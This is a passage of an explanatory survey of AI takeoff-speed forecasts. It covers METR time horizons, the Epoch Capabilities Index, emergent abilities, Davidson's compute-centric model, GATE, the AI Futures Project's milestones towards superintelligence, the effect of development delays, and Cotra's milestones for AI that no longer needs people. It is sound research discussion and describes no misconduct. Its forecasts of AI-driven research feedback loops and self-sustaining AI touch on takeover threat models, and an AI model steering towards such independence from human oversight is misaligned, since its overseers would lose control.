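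The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects every task equally could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it wouldn't change how fast the horizon doubles. If METR timed more skilled workers on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

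Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even an accurate horizon on these tasks reveals little about real work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than those extrapolations between June and October 2026. A bend in METR's data may therefore mostly reflect a change in the pace of progress on tasks that a computer can grade.

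If the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, it could eventually become infinite. This would not require superintelligence, since an AI would only need to succeed at least half the time at tasks of any length. METR found no sign of faster-than-exponential growth in models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted the data much better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

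The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty therefore has an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the results together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful.

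Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before. The increase sped up at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in the time horizon has also sped up.

In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, five points are about four months of progress, so by AI Impacts' measure the jump from GPT-6 Astra was at most four months, minus the time between the two releases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched Fable 5.2, which makes it less likely that the score was a fluke.

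Four months is also close to the size of the corrections to the index and the differences between its subject scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Epoch AI had first given the model 166. At the time, it scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, so its position relative to the trend depended on the subject. Bogaart and colleagues rightly called Fable's result "just one data point", and only later models can show whether the trend has bent again. METR also used the ECI to look for a feedback loop at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

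Models with high benchmark scores may not do equally good work outside the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI moves so quickly that AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is almost impossible to reach. Ten years of progress on the ECI would be 140 points. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it more than 100,000 times, enough to take it from one hour to fifty years of full-time work. A one-year jump in AI could matter a great deal but would fall below the threshold.

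### How the choice of scale creates or removes a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, models below a certain size got almost every three-digit addition wrong, while somewhat larger ones did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

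Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is its accuracy on one digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
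|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test counts only fully correct answers, a model's accuracy on each digit of an answer can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

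All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they can still be important. In a task like a bank transfer, where one wrong digit in the account number makes the result useless, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from weaker models. Some abilities therefore appear over a narrow range, but researchers can sometimes predict them with the right underlying measure.

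The time horizon has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For those systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. The scale can't explain the rapid growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

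How far a jump is ahead of its trend also depends on the shape the trend is expected to follow. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the warships that Grace used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

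METR's November update contains a possible future example. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But on a graded scale, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If this continues, the number of useful designs could rise suddenly from zero after a long period of steady improvement in their quality.

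## Davidson's measure of the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive work

If the trend in AI progress is steep enough, AI could go from doing a small part of human work to doing all of it within a few years without ever jumping ahead of that trend. Tom Davidson developed his 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate how steep the trend would be. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose this earlier period because he thought the main disagreement was about how long AI would be hugely useful before it matched people at everything.

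A cognitive task is any part of a job that happens in the brain or that somebody could in principle do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include working out why a pipe leaks and choosing a repair, but not the physical labour. *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if everyone who could profit from it used it.

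The words "could readily" make this a measure of capability. They mean that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. For example, if AI could process insurance claims after six months of changes to insurers' software, the task would count immediately, even if regulators kept the AI out for ten years. If insurers would need five years to reorganise, the task would not count yet. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task, though Davidson found that this rarely made much difference.

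Adoption could take much longer. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. He thought it would take about ten years for AI to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%, provided that AI systems pursued the goals people gave them.

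### How the model works

The model measures AI progress by effective compute, which is the number of computing operations used to train an AI multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a training run of the same size counts for ten times as much. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he cited had used about 3 × 10^24.
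2. Estimate how much it would take to reach the 20% mark. Davidson's best guess was 10^32, which leaves a 10,000-fold gap to cross during takeoff.
3. Calculate how quickly the largest training run grows. Its effective compute is the money spent on it, multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms.
4. Work out what share of tasks AI can now do, let it do that share of research and other work, and repeat the calculation for the next period.

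Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can do about 6% of tasks, and that investment then speeds up. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples each year until it reaches a limit, while total spending on those chips doubles about every three years. Each doubling of total past spending on hardware research doubles computing per dollar about five times, and each doubling of total past spending on software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient.

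In a simple version of the model where people do all the research, going from 20% to 100% of cognitive work takes about eight years. In the full version, which includes more bottlenecks, it takes about 12 years. Help from AI shortens this to about five years, because AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms and makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs.

If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and complete at least twice as much research. Running more AIs on the automated half increases output further, but only up to a point, because the project still depends on the human half. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and, under Davidson's guess about bottlenecks, at most the cube of that number. Automating half the tasks therefore makes research two to eight times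 as fast at first, before new discoveries become harder to find.

A simplified example shows how this shortens a takeoff. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases, and people working alone would need two years for each increase. Suppose also that AI does 20% of the work at the start and another 20% after each tenfold increase, and that it speeds up all progress by the minimum factor.

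| Tenfold increase | Share of the work AI does | Time without AI's help | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| Second | 40% | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| Third | 60% | 2 years | 0.8 years |
| Fourth | 80% | 2 years | 0.4 years |
| Total | | 8 years | 4 years |

If AI's share rises continuously instead of in steps, the total time falls to 3.2 years, two and a half times as fast as without AI. Davidson's simulations gave about the same ratio. The example assumes a larger effect from AI than the full model does in one way, since it lets AI speed up spending as much as research.

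### Three years, with a wide spread

Davidson's best guesses for every input gave a takeoff of about five years. Across 10,000 simulations that varied the inputs to allow for uncertainty, the median was about three years. One reason for the shorter time is that full automation needs relatively little computing in some simulations, which rules out a very large gap between the computing needed for 20% and for 100%. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

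The table below gives the results and Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for things the model leaves out. All are conditional on full automation becoming possible by 2100.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Simulations | Simulations with a lower computing requirement | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
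| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25%. He lengthened most of the simulated takeoffs by about 30%, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI or moving people to new tasks. But he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mainly because AI's abilities might improve suddenly. He described his probabilities as "still very much in flux".

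The estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. If the 20% and 100% marks refer only to tasks in hardware and software research, Davidson's median rises from three years to five. AI would probably reach the 20% mark in that research before reaching it in the whole economy, so the measured period would start earlier.

Davidson's estimate depends most on the computing needed for full automation, followed by the size of the gap. If full automation needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap from the 20% mark must be smaller than that. AI would also reach the 20% mark while the largest run still used few of the world's chips, leaving plenty of room to expand it. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 operations to about 10^31, his estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year rose to about 40%.

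The next most influential inputs after those two are how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. The top two are also the hardest to estimate, so the three-year median is much less certain than readers might assume from the number of simulations.

In the model, a slower takeoff also brings full automation sooner if the computing required for full automation stays the same. A larger gap means AI becomes useful for research earlier and has more time to help. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. This relationship need not hold if something outside the model slows takeoff. For example, if the last tasks required data that was hard to collect, both takeoff and the wait for full automation would be longer.

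### How a smooth takeoff can be fast

Even if AI improved continuously, Davidson gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than five years. He thought the gap between the 20% and 100% marks might be small, and that progress might be very fast by the time AI reached 20%. He expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow probably more than fivefold, and possibly a hundredfold, each year during takeoff.

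At fivefold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes almost six years and crossing a tenfold gap takes about 17 months. At a hundredfold a year, the larger gap takes two years and the smaller one takes six months, and none of these four cases requires a jump.

Very short takeoffs in the simulations came mostly from a small gap combined with a rapid increase in the share of the world's chips used for one training run. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold as of 2023, but would have room to grow only 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030. Existing chips can therefore make a takeoff fast for a while, but companies can use up this room for growth before takeoff begins.

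Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but disagreed that it would therefore be slow. He gave only about a 6% chance of a jump around human level equivalent to ten years of past progress. The length of a smooth takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap.

### The 20% mark and the size of the gap

Davidson called the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought that AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the world. In the simplified example, starting at 50% would shorten the takeoff from 3.2 years to 15 months. Starting at 10% would lengthen it to about four years if the curve extended below 20%.

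The mark is also hard to recognise. Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems together can do, so in 2023 he used revenue as a rough guide. AI earned at most about $100 billion a year, while 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion, so he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them. Revenue depends on adoption, so this method will underestimate AI's abilities whenever adoption is slow.

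The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, as Davidson acknowledged. Open Philanthropy's summary of his work gives several considerations that point in different directions:

- **Earlier AI models.** Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
- **Human brains.** People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship continued, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points. A tenfold larger AI model needs about 100 times the training, so the gap might be only 100-fold.
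- **Partly automated jobs.** The tasks in a job are closely connected, and businesses usually reorganise before they automate some of them. AI that can take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may be nearly capable of taking over all of it.
- **Long tasks.** AI might learn 20% of tasks by practising things that take seconds, but need practice on projects lasting months to learn the rest. That would make the gap larger than 100,000-fold.

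Davidson settled on a 10,000-fold gap but considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. The smallest gap would take about two years to cross, and the largest about 16, at the average pace in his simple model before any help from AI. The comparison with brains is particularly doubtful because it puts intelligence on a single scale, while AI is already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Davidson raised this objection himself and chose a larger gap than the comparison suggests partly because of it.

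The gap also affects tasks below the 20% mark, because the model's code derives the whole curve from it. Suppose somebody multiplies Davidson's estimate of the computing needed for full automation by 1,000 but keeps his estimate for the 20% mark. The code then makes the first 5% of tasks about 12 times easier to automate. A discovery about the hardest tasks need not be evidence about the easiest, although one possible defence of the code is that if difficult tasks are widely spread out, easy ones probably are too.

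### Tasks that resist automation

AI might reach the 20% mark with methods that never lead to 100%. Davidson wrote that machines and other simple methods may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked on farms, without coming close to automating the rest. AI could likewise take over work that rewards memory, constant attention or large amounts of training data, while remaining poor at other work. This possibility was Davidson's main reason for giving a 40% chance that takeoff would last more than five years.

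Davidson once gave more weight to the worry that the last 10% of tasks would hold everything back. He came to think that AI able to do the other 90% would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remaining tasks would soon be automated too. By his formula, automating 90% of research tasks would make research between 10 and 1,000 times as fast at first. The upper figure depends on his guess about bottlenecks, and could be closer to 30 if they are stronger than he assumed.

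His reply works if the remaining tasks need only more computing or better algorithms of the kind researchers already know how to develop. It is less convincing if they need slow experiments, scarce data or a different approach to AI. The model includes some such limits, including a shortage of computing for experiments, but assumes that enough computing with 2020 algorithms could in principle produce AI that does every cognitive task.

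Trent Kannegieter wrote a review giving five arguments for later dates than Davidson's, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it. One of Kannegieter's concerns was the quality of training data, which Davidson's model does not include. Davidson agreed that this was a limitation but thought it could make takeoff either slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could obtain better data.

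### GATE and attempts to date the 20% mark

Davidson's gap also appears in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. Let a be the share of tasks that AI has automated at the start, G the number of tenfold increases in effective compute needed to automate everything else, and n the number completed so far. The share of tasks that AI can automate is then:

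a + (1 − a) × n/G

If AI starts at 10%, two tenfold increases bring it to 55% when the gap is four tenfold increases, and to 100% when the gap is only two. GATE's users can choose the gap, and its size largely determines whether automation is sudden or gradual.

GATE calculates the investments that would give people the most consumption over time, rather than including a moment when investors suddenly recognize AI's potential. In a review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money from AI could pay for more chip factories.

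In its announcement, Epoch AI reported that even under cautious assumptions, the world would have enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. Economic growth would rise over roughly a decade to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. When they added investor uncertainty, weaker research incentives and workers who could not change tasks, growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks.

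These results support Davidson's view that partial automation could have large effects, but they are poor evidence about dates. Under GATE's standard settings, growth is 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The settings also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

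GATE also cannot represent a takeoff driven mainly by software. Potlogea and Ho explain that, in the model, software could become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. Davidson soon gave more attention to software. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2024), a transcript of a September 2023 talk, he called software a major driver of recent progress, and he later studied whether it could cause an explosion without more chips.

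Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, so a three-year takeoff would put the 20% mark at about 2040. An informal update of his model in 2025 moved full automation to about 2030. The update used newer data, in which effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original, and assumed that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In its central scenario, AI could do 20% of those tasks by the end of 2026 and all of them by the end of 2028.

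The 2.5% figure was a guess from a range of 1% to 10%, and the 2026 date applies only to AI research. To find out whether AI has reached 20% of all cognitive work, somebody would have to test it on a representative sample of jobs, weight the results by pay and estimate how long each employer would need to adapt. A researcher at Epoch AI tried a small test of this kind on tasks from one job, including building a working copy of GATE's website. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee does not show whether AI has reached 20% either, because an AI could fail at a job as a whole and still be able to take over a fifth of it.

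## Forecasts of the time between AI research milestones

Davidson's measure covers all cognitive work, and nobody has a good way to observe how much of that work AI can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead looked only at AI research and estimated how long AI would take to get from one level of skill at it to the next. It made these estimates for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December.

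### Four milestones and the gaps between them

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind those nine months. They defined four systems:

- **Superhuman coder.** With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.
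- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The same is true of all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** The AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice as large as that researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** At every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best human professional is twice as large as that professional's lead over the median one.

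The leads are ratios, so a lead "twice as large" is the ratio squared. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median one, a superintelligent researcher is nine times as good as the best.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need to cross it without AI or additional computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the research. A speed-up of 5 means a company using AI makes as much progress on its software in one week as people alone would make in five.

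| Gap | Years for humans alone (median and 80% range) | Speed-up at the start and end of the gap | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

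In the first row, the four years are for training an AI that can already write code to judge which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this might take new training exercises, more efficient use of computing power or a scientific advance. The speed-up grows by a steady percentage as the work proceeds, so each year of human work takes less time than the one before:

| Year of human work | Average speed-up | Calendar time |
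|---|---|---|
| First | 6-fold | 2.0 months |
| Second | 9-fold | 1.3 months |
| Third | 14-fold | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 20-fold | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 4.8 months |

The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher brings the median down to about four months.

The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. Those 13 months are longer than the three median gaps added together because any of the gaps might turn out to be very long. The 80% range ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the forecast allowed for almost any length of takeoff. The project also consulted four professional forecasters, who expected the first gap to take about six and a half months. Three of them expected the second to take a year.

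By the median estimates, people alone would need 118 years to cross all three gaps. The short median depends on the speed-up continuing to rise. If it reached 25 and stayed there, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years instead of six months.

### Where the speed-ups came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would write code about a hundred times as fast as people, but experiments would still take time to run. They estimated how much faster research would go if a company could concentrate its chips on the best project, run smaller experiments, catch errors early and test more things at once. They also allowed for the blind spots that identical AI copies would share. Multiplying these guesses gave a research speedup of 5.8 times, and they settled on 5.

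The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they rejected because it "feels too high". Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. The calculation that led to 26 had four steps:

1. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of their own time. This reduces the gain from 30-fold to about 7-fold.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers triples progress.
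3. Making every researcher as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5.
4. The loss of variety among researchers cuts the result roughly in half.

The agreement between the two methods is less impressive than it seems, because both include the factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. The estimate of how much a shortage of computing power slows research also relied on informal polls, one of which had six respondents. Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed this, and later added a notice that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

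The 19-year figure is just as sensitive. They assumed that reaching an AI as good as the median researcher takes ten years of research and that reaching a superhuman researcher takes five more, which raises the total by half, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to rise by half two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. If reaching a superhuman researcher took ten more years instead of five, the total would double from 10 to 20 and then double twice more to 80, so the next gap would take 60 years.

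### Objections to the forecast

A common objection is that a bottleneck would limit the speed-up, as Thorstad argued about intelligence explosions in general. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that better researchers also choose better experiments, so an AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable could make ten times as much progress with the same number. Their reply answers the simple version of the objection, but it requires AI to become far better than any person at choosing experiments. They expected this partly because the best researchers are already far ahead of typical ones, with no sign of a limit.

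Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questioned whether anything could make research 2,500 times as fast, as it becomes by the end of the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, AI would make about a decade of progress every day or so. The essay also criticized *AI 2027* for saying too little about which activities make up AI research, and so about which abilities an AI would need to speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that the speed-up must level off somewhere, but thought the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000 times. By their own figures that is true, because AI would be nearly superintelligent by then, but a limit of 25 times would change the story completely.

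Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a more serious objection in an essay for Epoch AI. They argued that AI research depends so heavily on data and on computing power for experiments that faster software progress would run into diminishing returns after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they expected higher returns, because the usual estimates measure how much less computing power existing abilities need over time and undercount entirely new abilities. They may be right about the undercounting, but they based their own figure for the returns on guesses about how long people would need to cross the gaps, not on a measurement.

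### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original forecast. It predicts both when AI will take over coding and what happens afterwards, and it allows the supply of chips to grow during the takeoff. It starts from an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast.

The project also loosened its definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The AI now only has to match a team in which everybody is as good as the company's best researcher, and no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. Cunningham's survey of definitions lists the older, stricter wording under the new model. The difference affects comparisons between forecasts because a looser definition brings the milestone forward and lengthens the time from there to superintelligence, even if nothing else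 changes.

The project judged whether progress would accelerate by comparing how long successive doublings of the research speed-up would take once AI did all the research. In the original forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the last if only the AI's judgement about experiments improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the old assumption and almost four years under the new one. More chips would shorten the new estimate. In 38% of the new simulations, the doublings still got faster.

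The change came mainly from a new estimate of how quickly AI gets better at judging experiments. The project based this estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved from below-average to top human performance on other tasks. This is better evidence than a guess about years of human work, although AI may not improve at research at the same rate as it did at those tasks.

Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not much trust the model's forecasts of dates, and trusted its forecasts of takeoff speeds even less. He expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than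 the exact inputs.

The project also found mistakes in its original forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland made changes in May 2025 in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. A larger correction followed in December, because the old model had in effect assumed that software progress never gets harder, and a programming error had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Correcting these mistakes and making other changes moved the date from January 2027 to December 2031 in a comparison using Lifland's median inputs.

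### How the forecast has compared with events

None of the four milestones has clearly been reached, so nobody can yet check the forecast gaps between them, only the predictions about earlier events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The average rose to 75% when they weighted each prediction equally instead of each category. If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

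By August 2026, AI Futures Project's estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%. In the same update, it admitted that some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong. In the scenario, China's government combined the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened. The public also paid much more attention to AI in the scenario than one survey showed.

Meanwhile, forecasts of when the takeoff would begin moved closer to the original dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

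In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. For the coding method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled the speed of coding at AI companies and that the gain above normal speed would double every five months. He thought a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to the Automated Coder. To reach that, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

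All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But they had chosen the inputs to each method themselves, and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The August model also accounted for a company's need to train a new AI model before it benefits from most software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

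The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

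A change this large within three months shows that the forecast depends heavily on a few inputs. At the low end of METR's range, where the rate is only 1.3 times the historical one, AI would have contributed very little.

### What a delay would achieve

The project also uses the model to compare ways of slowing AI down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

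The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime. In most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards advanced AI. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

Anthropic has also said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research. Lifland estimated that doing so throughout the takeoff would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they interrupt the feedback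 loop every time a company develops a better model.

These estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. An error in the model's overall speed would affect all of them, but a company that keeps doing research during a pause would still lose less time than one that stops. The estimates also assume the waiting period applies to every small improvement, which Lifland called generous. A company that could avoid the rule by releasing many minor updates would lose much less time.

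### Cotra's test of removing people

The project's looser definition of a superhuman researcher asks whether a company would rather lose its AI systems or its people. Ajeya Cotra used the same idea for a set of milestones that she published at Planned Obsolescence in April 2026:

- **Adequacy** is the first point at which AI can make any progress in a field after all the people have left.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people.
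- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would speed progress up.

Although harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, farming has not even reached adequacy, because there would be no harvest without people. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person working with a chess program only makes it play worse. The invented figures below show how a company could pass the milestones in AI research, with its progress using both people and AI set to 100 at every stage.

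| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| Parity | 31 | 30 |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 75 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 2 |

Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold she called arbitrary. She warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The table shows why, since the phrase "AI can do AI research" could describe any row from adequacy onwards.

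The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher milestone comes slightly after parity, because AI working alone has to beat a team of the best human researchers, not just the company's existing staff. People might still be useful at that point, so a takeoff measured from this milestone starts earlier than one measured from supremacy.

In April, Cotra thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it had not already done so. She expected parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expected AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and mines, to reach the same three milestones later because it requires robots and many physical skills. Production is also more disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argued that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought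 it might never exist.

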